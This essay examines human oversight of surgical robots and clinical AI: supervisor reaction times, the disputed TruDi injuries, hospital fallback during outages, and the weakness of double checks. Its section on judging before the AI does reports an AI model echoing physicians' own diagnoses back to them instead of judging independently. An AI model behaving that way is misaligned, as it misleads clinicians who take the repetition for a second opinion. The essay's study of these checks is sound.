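The nephrectomy robot cuts at up to 2 millimetres per second. At that speed, if the needle turned straight towards the tumour from the edge of a 6-millimetre margin, it would reach the tumour in 3 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the movement, recognise it as an error and give the command to stop. The cutting arm responds within about 0.002 seconds of losing its signal, so nearly all of the delay comes from the supervisor.

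Suppose the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds (an invented figure). The table shows what happens at faster speeds.

| Cutting speed | Time to cross 6 mm | Time to cross 2.17 mm | Distance the needle travels in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 3.0 s | 1.1 s | 3 mm |
| 4 mm/s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 6 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 7.5 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 15 mm |

At 2 millimetres per second, the needle stops halfway through the margin, but at 5 millimetres per second, the limit that Kilmer and colleagues set for movements near tissue but not touching it, the needle would already be in the tumour. A hospital that wanted quicker operations would therefore do better to save time elsewhere than to raise the cutting speed. Much of the robot's extra time went on switching between the positions for taking pictures and for cutting, and an extra arm for the camera could reduce that.

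Even 3 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes the needle starts 6 millimetres away. On average, the closest cut came within 2.17 millimetres of the tumour. From there the supervisor would have about 1.1 seconds, less than the 1.5 in the example. A needle that started 6 millimetres away and drifted towards the tumour at a shallow angle of 10 degrees would travel about 35 millimetres before reaching it. That would take 17 seconds, but such a small drift is also much harder to see.

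The supervisor may not see the error. Kilmer and colleagues also tested a version of the robot that took one picture at the start and never updated it, and all four attempts failed. In one, the supervisor halted the robot because the cutting tool had come too close to the vacuum cup. In the other three, the robot cut into the tumour and nobody stopped it.

The researchers may have been willing to let a bad cut continue because no patient was at risk. But the difference makes sense, because anyone watching can see two tools about to collide, whereas healthy tissue hides the tumour during the deep cuts. Having three seconds to respond doesn't help much if the supervisor can't tell that anything is wrong.

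The robot has four layers of protection, which depend on its planning software to different degrees.

| Layer | How it works | Does it depend on the planning software? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The supervisor sees each planned cut on a screen, and the cutting arm waits for approval | Yes |
| Speed limit | The motion controller caps the speed for each phase of the operation | The controller enforces the cap, whatever speed the plan asks for |
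| Software stop | The supervisor shuts down the program that sends movements to the arms | No |
| Hardware stop | An assistant blocks outside commands at the robot's own control panel, or unplugs the cutting tool | No |

The last two layers work even if the planning software has frozen or is sending bad commands. Unplugging the tool is crude and requires a person to decide to do it, but like the circuit AECL added to the Therac-25, it cuts off the dangerous energy whatever the software is doing.

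An automatic stop removes that delay for some faults. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over instruments in simulated surgery. A separate program monitors the robot for abnormal force, excessive speed and persistent shaking. If it detects any of these, it overrides the planner and keeps the robot still until it receives an outside signal to resume. A similar monitor could catch a jammed or runaway surgical arm in much less than a second. It would probably miss a smooth, slow cut in the wrong place, because the movement itself would be normal.

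Kilmer and colleagues treat plan approval as the main protection against a bad cut. The supervisor can take as long as she needs to review a plan, but she has to judge it from the software's picture of the kidney. She asked for new plans when that picture differed substantially from what she could see. In separate tests, the software misplaced the centre of the tumour by an average of 2.13 millimetres during the deep cuts, an error that would be hard to spot by eye.

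Supervisors could also become complacent as the robot improves. If only one plan in 1,000 were bad, a supervisor who oversaw one operation a day, with ten planned cuts, would see a bad plan about every 100 days. An independent measurement would help more than an instruction to stay alert. Kilmer and colleagues suggest using ultrasound or fluorescence imaging for this, to alert the surgeon to a mismatch with the software's picture. However, the cuts leave air gaps that ultrasound waves can't cross.

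### The disputed TruDi injuries

A surgeon who fully controls an instrument may still depend on a machine to locate it. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

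*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after AI was added. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years with AI, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. These described injuries to at least ten people, and most allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

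Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. In one suit, the patient argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI, and alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the injuries. Both cases were still open when Reuters published its report in February 2026.

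The number of reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. If surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations, the rate per operation would not have changed, and the reports don't include the number of operations. The FDA can also receive several reports about one incident, and many reports lack detail. Some may record only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, which is how Integra describes them.

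The lawsuits don't settle the question either. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the injuries could reflect a fault in the system or something particular to his technique or patients. Comparing the instrument's position on TruDi's screen with the location of the damage on a scan would provide better evidence. Injury rates per operation with the old and new software, for the same group of surgeons, would also help.

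If the allegations are true, the surgeon's control of the instrument did not protect these patients, because he was acting on false information. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". TruDi does not move anything, so a scale that grades robots by what they do would not capture this danger.

More surgeons will soon depend on systems of this kind. In July 2026 the FDA authorised TESSA, which overlays an AI model of a patient's joint on live video during keyhole surgery (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). TESSA went through the De Novo route, for devices with no earlier equivalent, so later products can win clearance by showing that they are similar to it. A surgeon can test any such display by touching the instrument to a visible landmark and checking that the display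 matches. This takes a few seconds and does not rely on the AI, but it works only when a landmark is in view.

### What robots add for patients

Kilmer and colleagues note that a robot like the da Vinci gives the surgeon a better view, finer movements and a more comfortable position. Surgeons took up robots for these advantages, not for help with decisions. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes a major shift from ordinary keyhole surgery to robots in urology, gynaecology and general surgery over the past two decades.

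Kilmer and colleagues cite a comparison of three methods of partial nephrectomy: open surgery through a large incision, keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and keyhole surgery with a robot. All three removed the whole tumour about equally often. Both keyhole methods led to fewer complications and shorter hospital stays than open surgery, but open surgery was quicker and left the kidney without blood for less time.

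Most of the advantage over open surgery therefore comes from the smaller incisions, which patients can also have without a robot. Compared with hand-held keyhole surgery, the robot's extra benefit was less blood loss, a smaller gain than the one over open surgery. The comparison covers only one type of operation. A robot may help more when a surgeon has to stitch where hand-held instruments can barely reach, and less in simple operations.

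### Who gets to practise

The same design can leave trainees with little to do. In open surgery, the surgeon usually needs someone to hold tissue aside, so a resident takes part and can gradually take on more of the operation. A surgeon at a robot's console controls all the instruments herself and can operate just as well without the resident, who can watch on a screen.

Matthew Beane did fieldwork on surgical training in hospitals and described residents who got little time at the robot's controls. Fieldwork is a good way to learn how a problem arises, but it can't show how common the problem is across hospitals. Training programmes can also change after a study is done.

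Hospitals could record how long each resident controls the robot, and which steps she performs, without much trouble. These records would show differences that a count of operations misses. Suppose two residents each attend 50 robotic operations, and one controls the robot for 40 minutes each time while the other does so for five. The first gets 33 hours of practice and the second about four, but both can truthfully log 50 operations.

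Giving residents more time at the controls makes operations slower, and the patient on the table gains nothing from the lesson. But if experienced surgeons keep the controls to themselves, patients ten years later will have less practiced surgeons. Residents can do some of their practice on models. Kilmer and colleagues describe hydrogel kidneys that other researchers made with simulated blood flow. A resident could cut into one badly and learn from the mistake, but would still need supervised practice on patients, whose tissue varies more than a model's.

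Robots that do a step by themselves could make the problem worse. ARPA-H, an American government agency that helped pay for the nephrectomy robot, also has a programme to develop autonomous surgical robots, according to *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026). The report predicts that autonomy will arrive in increments, with people remaining at the centre.

Some of today's residents may spend part of their careers approving a robot's cuts. The surgeon in the kidney experiment could have finished any of the operations by hand. A supervisor who had only approved plans could stop the robot but would then need to call someone else to finish. She might also be worse at spotting a bad plan because she had never made such cuts herself. As with doctors who learn diagnosis alongside AI, it would be safer to require some competence without the machine before allowing anyone to supervise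 it.

### When the surgeon has to open the patient

Stopping a robot does not make the patient safe if an artery is bleeding. The hydrogel kidneys contained no blood, so the experiment did not test this situation. Kilmer and colleagues say the robot would need new abilities to control bleeding, and until it has them, a person would have to do it.

In keyhole surgery, with or without a robot, the last resort is conversion to open surgery. In a robotic operation, the team moves the robot out of the way, and the surgeon makes a large incision and continues by hand with ordinary instruments. Heavy bleeding, unexpected anatomy or a fault in the robot may make this necessary. The patient then depends on the surgeon's skill in open surgery, which she has little reason to practise when she operates with a robot.

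Converting to open surgery partway through a robotic operation gives surgeons hardly any practice at it. If a surgeon does 100 robotic operations a year and converts 2% of them (both figures are invented), she converts only two. Those two are likely to be among her most difficult cases, and she may have to work quickly. An older surgeon who did hundreds of open operations before robots arrived can draw on that experience. A younger one may have done very few, and she can't build the skill gradually on easy patients if nearly all of them have keyhole surgery.

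Supporters of robots reply that surgeons need the skill less often, because fewer complications now require open surgery. This could outweigh a considerable loss of skill. Let *c* be the share of operations that surgeons convert and *h* the chance of serious harm in each conversion. Patients are better off with the new arrangement, as far as conversions are concerned, if

$$c_{\text{new}}\,h_{\text{new}} < c_{\text{old}}\,h_{\text{old}}$$

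Suppose that surgeons used to convert 10% of keyhole operations to open surgery and seriously harmed 5% of the patients in those conversions. That is five in every 1,000 keyhole patients. If surgeons now convert 2% but seriously harm 15% of those patients because they are out of practice, the total falls to three in 1,000, even though each conversion is three times as dangerous. The total would be higher than before only if the risk in each conversion rose above 25%.

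The reply is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that each hospital would have to collect. The risk per conversion to open surgery could also rise without any loss of surgical skill. If robots allow surgeons to deal with minor bleeding through the small incisions, only the worst cases will need conversion, and these would go badly more often even in expert hands. To tell whether surgeons had lost skill or the cases had become harder, a hospital would have to compare patients with similar injuries or test surgeons' open technique on models.

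The calculation also leaves out a better option. In the example, a hospital that converted 2% of operations to open surgery and kept the old 5% risk would harm only one patient in 1,000. It could keep the risk at 5% by having a few surgeons regularly practise open surgery, making sure one of them can reach the operating theatre within minutes, and having the whole team rehearse moving the robot aside. Robotic surgeons wouldn't all need to be experts in open surgery, but each would need enough skill to control the bleeding until a colleague arrived.

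A few surgeons trained in open surgery can take over when one robot fails or one patient bleeds, but they could not cover every theatre if a fault stopped all the hospital's robots at once.

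## Whether care can continue when the systems stop

Hospitals have already had to work without almost all of their computers. In August 2026, JPS Hospital in Fort Worth, Texas, took its systems offline after noticing suspicious activity. On the 11th day, ambulances were still taking stroke, trauma and heart attack patients elsewhere, according to CBS News' *JPS outage leaves patients without critical medications*. Some outpatients had run out of arthritis drugs because the outage cut off access to their prescription histories. During an outage, care depends on the hospital's fallback, meaning the staff, skills, supplies and procedures it can use when a system is unavailable.

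### How dependence builds up

Hospitals usually come to depend on a system through small, sensible decisions. Paper charts take up space and go out of date, so wards stop stocking them. Managers then match staffing to the automated workload. An emergency radiologist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago used to need at least 75 seconds to write an X-ray report, and now takes about 45 to review one that AI has drafted, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. If a hospital planned its shifts around 45 seconds, reporting the same X-rays would take two-thirds longer on a day without AI.

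Tools also share networks or suppliers. In January 2026, a fault in the patient administration system on New Zealand's South Island also disrupted the hospitals' electronic whiteboards and MedChart application, which took information from it (Otago Daily Times' *Another IT outage hits southern hospitals*). In March 2025, a fault in Oracle's record software affected six American veterans' hospitals and the Department of Defense for about five and a half hours, according to TechRadar's *Major Oracle outage hits US Federal health record systems*. An AI tool that reads from such a record can stop working when the record system fails, even if nothing is wrong with the tool.

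A hospital can lose its systems without being attacked. The 2017 WannaCry attack infected 34 English hospital trusts. According to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, another 46 reported disruption because they had taken precautions or shared systems with an infected organisation.

Staff who rely on a digital system stop practising the manual procedure. A nurse who joined after the hospital stopped using paper charts may never have filled one in. Hospitals can also lose the people who know how to restore the system. New Zealand's health service had cut about a third of its digital jobs before an outage in January 2026, and a staff email about the outage mentioned "a gap in knowledge around who is on-call", according to RNZ's *Health NZ confirms another major tech outage* (2026). This doesn't show that the cuts caused the outage, but they may have made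 it harder to find the right person.

### What outages have done to care

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Staff had to repair each computer by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect cyberattacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they reported disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data (34%).

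The team identified 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 directly concerned patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. The study checked only whether a system responded to a signal from outside, so it could not detect workarounds inside the hospital. It also did not measure what happened to patients.

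The attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London, provides better evidence of harm. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. The table shows how many appointments the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed, using figures from Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024), SC Media UK and NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

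| Period | Planned procedures postponed | Outpatient appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 814 | 900 |
| Second week | 320 | 1,294 |
| A later week that summer | 100 | 1,286 |
| Sixteenth week | 5 | 6 |
| Total over 16 weeks | 1,710 | 10,152 |

Procedures recovered much faster than outpatient appointments, probably because the trusts saved their limited laboratory capacity for the patients who needed it most. The trusts still postponed 111 cancer treatments in the second week.

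One patient died after a long wait for a blood test result, and an investigation named the wait as one of several contributing factors, according to BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the ransomware attack. Care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one and moderate harm in 14. These counts depend on staff reporting what went wrong, which is harder when they are busy and the reporting system may be down too.

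### Whether more patients die

In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used claims from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because the hospital had admitted them without knowing an attack was coming.

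The researchers compared these patients' death rate with that of patients discharged in the five weeks before. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, so the researchers also measured the difference in death rates at hospitals not under attack and subtracted it.

In their working paper, a ransomware attack raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The rise was 1.2 points, or 36%, when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later. These increases amount to one extra death in hospital for every 80 to 130 patients. In the final version, the increase is 34–38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

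However, the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have delayed discharges, so some dying patients who would have gone home or to a hospice died on the ward instead. That would raise deaths in hospital without any more patients dying. Outages can delay discharges. During one at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston in 2026, a man could not move to a recovery centre because staff couldn't complete his electronic documents, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026).

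A real increase could also be harder to detect over 30 days, because more patients die from other causes in that time. The larger effect in the most severe attacks, 1.3 to 1.9 points, fits either explanation. The study is good evidence that attacks disrupt care for very sick people, but the number of deaths they cause is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. But Pham and colleagues found that near one attacked hospital, the share of people who survived with good brain function after their hearts stopped outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report this result in their review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. The numbers were probably small, since one survivor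 among 22 patients would give 4.5%, but a longer ambulance trip or a crowded emergency department could easily be fatal for these patients.

The review by Straw and colleagues covers 59 studies from 13 countries. Most are descriptive, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. Some clinicians who lost access to an online chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory. A French hospital cancelled operations because it could no longer verify that its instruments were sterile. If nobody recorded an allergy at admission, the ward was unlikely to discover it later. In each case, the hospital lost a safety check that the computer had been doing.

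### What this says about AI

Most of this evidence is about failures of record systems, laboratories and whole networks, so it applies only indirectly to AI. If only the AI fails, staff can still see the patient's chart, order blood tests and phone each other.

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes one of the few documented failures of an AI tool by itself. Software that looked for broken ribs on chest X-rays stopped for 14 days in 2023 because its processors were overloaded. Patients had 3,610 X-rays in that time, but the failure didn't delay anyone's care because the software was running alongside the normal service and radiologists were still writing their own reports. The result would have been different if the hospital had already cut its radiologists' hours.

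Straw and colleagues list drug-dispensing cabinets and digital medication systems among the equipment that failed during cyberattacks, but many other failures happened at the same time. Nobody seems to have published a similar account of a hospital losing a whole fleet of robots.

*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* points out that AI can also fail silently. Staff won't switch to paper forms while the screen still looks normal.

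### What a fallback contains

A fallback plan starts with a rule for when to switch and a named person who can give the order. Mass General Brigham moved more than 12 hospitals to paper as a precaution, before it knew what had caused its outage. Under a similar rule for AI, radiologists might read a scan themselves if no result has appeared after ten minutes. A time limit won't catch wrong results that arrive on time, so in that case the order to switch has to come from whoever tracks the tool's results across patients.

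The hospital needs enough people who can do the work by hand. It should count them by shift, since four pharmacists who can calculate children's doses are little help at night if they all work days. It also needs mostly cheap supplies, such as order forms, drug charts and labels, and a way to open the drug cabinets without the network.

Information is harder to replace. Sarah Dalton, who leads New Zealand's senior doctors' union, told RNZ that a patient's medication history is difficult to find by hand, especially if the patient is too ill to help. A ward could print a list of each patient's drugs, allergies and recent results every few hours, or save it on a computer that works without the network. It also needs paper copies of emergency protocols, because some hospitals in the review lost access to their protocols when the internal website went down.

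If a hospital's plan for system failures leaves something out, staff will improvise. *When all computers shut down*, a paper about an attack on an Israeli hospital, describes an Irish orthopaedic service that used printed scans and sometimes WhatsApp to arrange transfers between hospitals. Israeli data security law prohibits using WhatsApp in this way. A hospital should find out which workarounds are legal before it needs them.

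Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare too little for working without their systems. A drill would show whether the forms are in place and whether staff can use them. A department that uses AI to help read scans could turn it off for a morning, with extra staff on hand, and count how many scans people read. That count would be a better basis for planning than reading speeds from before the AI was introduced, because some readers may have slowed down since then and others may never have worked without it.

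The plan has to cover long outages as well as short ones. Hospitals work without their usual systems for more than 24 days on average after a successful cyberattack, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The American health system AnMed still had ten facilities closed a week after an attack in 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*). Staff can get through six hours with printed drug lists and some overtime, but after a week the lists are out of date and the staff are exhausted.

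Returning to electronic records after an outage carries its own risk. Suppose a nurse gives a drug at noon and records it on paper. If the electronic record comes back at two o'clock and shows the dose as overdue, another nurse could give it again. Staff therefore need to enter the paper records before anyone relies on the electronic ones, and an earlier WHDH report says that Mass General Brigham's procedures include this step. Staff also need time to do this. *IT issues continue to plague Southern hospitals*, in the Otago Daily Times, describes a New Zealand doctor who lost some discharge summaries in a fault and had to rewrite them from memory.

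### One day without AI

Suppose a radiology department needed 100 hours of reading a day before it introduced AI, then cut its readers' hours to 56, the same percentage cut as in the MASAI breast-screening trial. Applying that cut to a whole department is an assumption, because the trial covered only screening. One morning the AI fails. Scans still arrive, the readers are as fast as they were before the AI, and nobody can work late that day.

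The day's scans now take 100 hours of work again, but the department has only 56 hours available. The table, which uses invented hours, divides the work by how much harm a day's delay could do.

| Order | Type of scan | Hours needed | Hours available | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergencies, such as a suspected stroke or internal bleeding | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | Patients whose treatment that day depends on the result | 25 | 25 | 0 |
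| 3 | Outpatients with worrying symptoms | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Routine screening | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| | Total | 100 | 56 | 44 |

All the emergency scans get read, but 44% of the day's work waits. If the failed AI also sorted the scans by urgency, a person first has to sort them using the doctors' request forms.

The screening mammograms should wait until two radiologists can read each one. Using a single reader would cut those 40 hours to 20, but a cancer that one reader misses may go unnoticed until the next screening, perhaps two years later. A few days' wait does very little harm to most women who come for routine screening.

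When the AI comes back, the leftover scans need only about 25 hours of reading (56% of 44). But each new day's scans already fill all 56 hours, so the department never catches up unless it finds extra time. If the AI was down for *d* days, the readers' hours are a share *f* of the former total, and they can work an extra share *s* of their current hours once it returns, then

$$\text{days to clear the backlog} = \frac{d\,(1-f)}{s}$$

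With one day lost and 10% overtime, clearing the backlog takes 0.44 divided by 0.1, or 4.4 working days. At that rate, a 24-working-day outage would take about 106 working days to clear, or roughly five months. A hospital would have to send scans elsewhere long before then.

The example assumes that radiologists can still see the scans. During one cyberattack in the review by Straw and colleagues, a breast unit could not access its screening mammograms, so having more radiologists would not have helped. Some women's results came after the 30-day legal limit.

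### Whether the hospital can afford it

Keeping spare staff in reserve costs money and can deprive patients of care. To be fully covered if the AI failed, the department in the example would have to keep the 44 radiologist hours a day that it cut, or 11,000 hours over 250 working days. If the AI failed on five of those days, the department would need only 220 of those hours, or 2%. Radiologists could have spent the other 98% reading scans for people on a waiting list instead of waiting for a failure.

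This is a good argument against keeping the old staffing level purely as insurance, but a weaker one against keeping a small reserve, because a hospital with no spare staff may also do worse on ordinary days. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that death rates tended to be higher in English hospitals with more of their beds occupied and lower in those with more staff. Other differences between the hospitals could explain this, but it is a reason to doubt that all spare staff time is wasted. The reserve staff can also do useful work that can wait, such as teaching or reading routine scans without AI to stay in practice.

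Sharing a reserve is cheaper than each organisation keeping a full one of its own. When ransomware disrupted OneBlood, a large American blood supplier, in 2024, 20 other blood centres sent it about 3,700 units of red cells and 1,400 of platelets, according to *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply*. No single centre had to keep enough blood to replace OneBlood's supply. Radiology departments could likewise agree to read each other's urgent scans during an outage.

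Such an agreement works only if the partner's systems are running. The CrowdStrike update disrupted a third of the hospitals in the study on the same day, so a partner with the same software might have needed help itself. A department should look for a partner that uses a different AI supplier and a different network, and check that it can send images there when its own network is down.

When ransomware hit rural hospitals, the nearest hospital that had not been attacked was four to seven times as far away as it was for urban ones, according to research cited by Straw and colleagues. A distant radiologist can still read a scan if the images get through, but a stroke patient can't wait for a long ambulance ride. Rural hospitals therefore need to keep more of their own staff and supplies for emergencies, even though they can probably least afford to.

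## Which safeguards keep human checks working

Hospitals also need human checks to work on ordinary days, when the machines are running. For decades they have required a second nurse to verify certain drugs before the first gives them, but this check works less well than most staff assume.

### Double checks without AI

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) wants hospitals to stop requiring independent double checks of medicines, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Westbrook runs a patient-safety research centre in Sydney. Her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses of medicine at a children's hospital, which required these checks for 3,563 of the doses.

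| How the nurses did the required check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| One nurse told the other what to expect | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Partly or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't, counting even small departures from procedure. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Given the statistical uncertainty, double-checking could still be useful, lowering the odds of an error by up to a third. Nurses checked independently only 36 times in the study, too few to show whether independent checks work.

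When a double-check wasn't required, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses. They made 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest. A nurse who asks a colleague to check a dose may already have a specific doubt, which tells the colleague what to look for.

Other research on double checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones. Westbrook also cites an American pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks and saw no rise in reported errors. But staff report only the errors they notice, and they may notice fewer without a second check.

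By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checking did not clearly differ from those that double-checked every drug, which would be odd if double-checking explained the gap.

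In 2026, Westbrook's team published a trial of independent double-checking. In simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals looked for planted drug errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately.

| Share of planted errors caught | One nurse | Two nurses checking separately |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
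| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the errors when working in pairs. This figure describes each nurse's effort, but the pairs caught more errors overall. That benefit came entirely from the experienced nurses, and the drop in detection among the others could be due to chance.

The pairs still did worse than two independent checks would have. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, so two fully independent nurses would both miss 11.4% (33.7% of 33.7%). The pairs missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in each pair did as well as a nurse working alone, the second missed about two-thirds of the errors that the first had missed (22.3 divided by 33.7).

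One explanation comes from *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American drug-safety organisation. It distinguishes one person's mental slip, such as a miscalculation, from an error with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. A second person rarely repeats the slip but may well misread the same label. Talking together doesn't necessarily help either. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check all reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step and didn't recognise it as wrong.

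ISMP wants hospitals to keep double checks for a few tasks and do them properly. In its example, the prescriber, the software, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate the patient's body surface area for a chemotherapy dose, but nobody confirms that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. Checking the treatment schedule could prevent a serious error, while another calculation would add almost nothing.

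Specific instructions also help. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses doing the second check with an ordinary checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient drug errors. With a checklist that told them to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80%. But a signed checklist doesn't prove that anyone checked. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking.

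A clinician who reviews an AI's output is usually in the position of the 92.5%. In ISMP's example of a bad check, a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" A screen that shows a diagnosis beside an "accept" button similarly gives the clinician the answer before the check.

### Judging before the AI does

Several safeguards are meant to restore some of the human checks' independence from the AI or robot, or to show when that independence has been lost. Others protect clinicians' skills or add a barrier that works even when no one is paying attention.

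| Safeguard | Displacement it guards against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Dependence on the machine | Time on every case | Experiments with mixed results |
| Showing output only on request | Dependence on the machine | Some time, and easy to bypass | Part of the MASAI trial, but not tested separately there |
| Giving a reason for accepting or rejecting | Dependence on the machine | Time and irritation | Experiments, mostly outside hospitals |
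| Planting test errors | A check that has become a formality | Staff time, and the risk that a test error escapes | Tests of double checks |
| Tracking override rates | A check that has become a formality | Reviewing a sample of cases | Proposed |
| Regular unassisted practice | Loss of people who can do the check | Slower or worse care during practice | Proposed |
| Hard limits | Removal of a check | Blocking some correct orders | Long use in machines and drug safety |

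A clinician who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer has to examine the case, and she then has something to compare with that answer. She may also remember the patient better, since people retain information they produce themselves better than information they only read, according to AHRQ. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such measures reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this kind failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures failed most with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

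*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial that compared AI as a first and a second opinion, gives no clear support for having physicians judge a case before they see the AI's opinion. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked through written cases. Those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion had a final score of 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher.

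This isn't surprising, because the AI alone scored as well as either group. When the advice is good, anything that weakens its influence reduces accuracy. The trial didn't deliberately include wrong advice, so it can't show how much judging the case before seeing the advice protects against errors in it.

The trial also found that the AI often repeated physicians' diagnoses. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The program had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% without the physician's answers. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion, so the software should withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has replied. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests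 recording both judgements separately before sharing either, though only as a hypothesis to test.

Recording physicians' answers before they consult the AI also lets a hospital count how often the AI changes them. Everett and colleagues needed those first answers to find that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

A hospital can get part of the same benefit with less effort by hiding the output until the clinician asks for it, as the MASAI trial did with AI marks on mammograms. A radiologist who has already searched the image is less likely to treat a lack of marks as a sign that nothing is there. Because she could reveal the marks before searching, the software should log how long she looked at the image first.

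Requiring clinicians to give a reason makes it harder for them to accept AI advice without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of writing with AI, describes earlier research in which people relied less on AI if they had to consider why it might be wrong. They also found the most effective measures frustrating. If software demands a reason only when clinicians reject its advice, it pushes busy doctors towards accepting, because that takes one click instead of a written sentence. It would be safer to require a reason for either choice, but only for a small set of dangerous decisions.

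Cheaper measures, such as explanations and warnings, look less dependable. In one experiment, deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11%, and explanations did not prevent it (Miliard, *JAMA research*). In experiments with a medical setting, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*), but clinicians may soon stop reading a warning that appears on every case. Developers can also prevent some misreadings before release by testing how users interpret the display (Militello, Diiulio and Wilson, 2025, *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*).

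### Testing the checkers

If errors are rare, a reviewer can stop checking for months before anyone notices. A hospital can find out sooner by planting errors in the queue, such as a tenfold overdose for an invented patient, and recording whether the reviewer stops them. ISMP describes a 2001 study in which researchers put artificial errors into drug carts and sample pharmacy orders, and checkers caught 95% of them.

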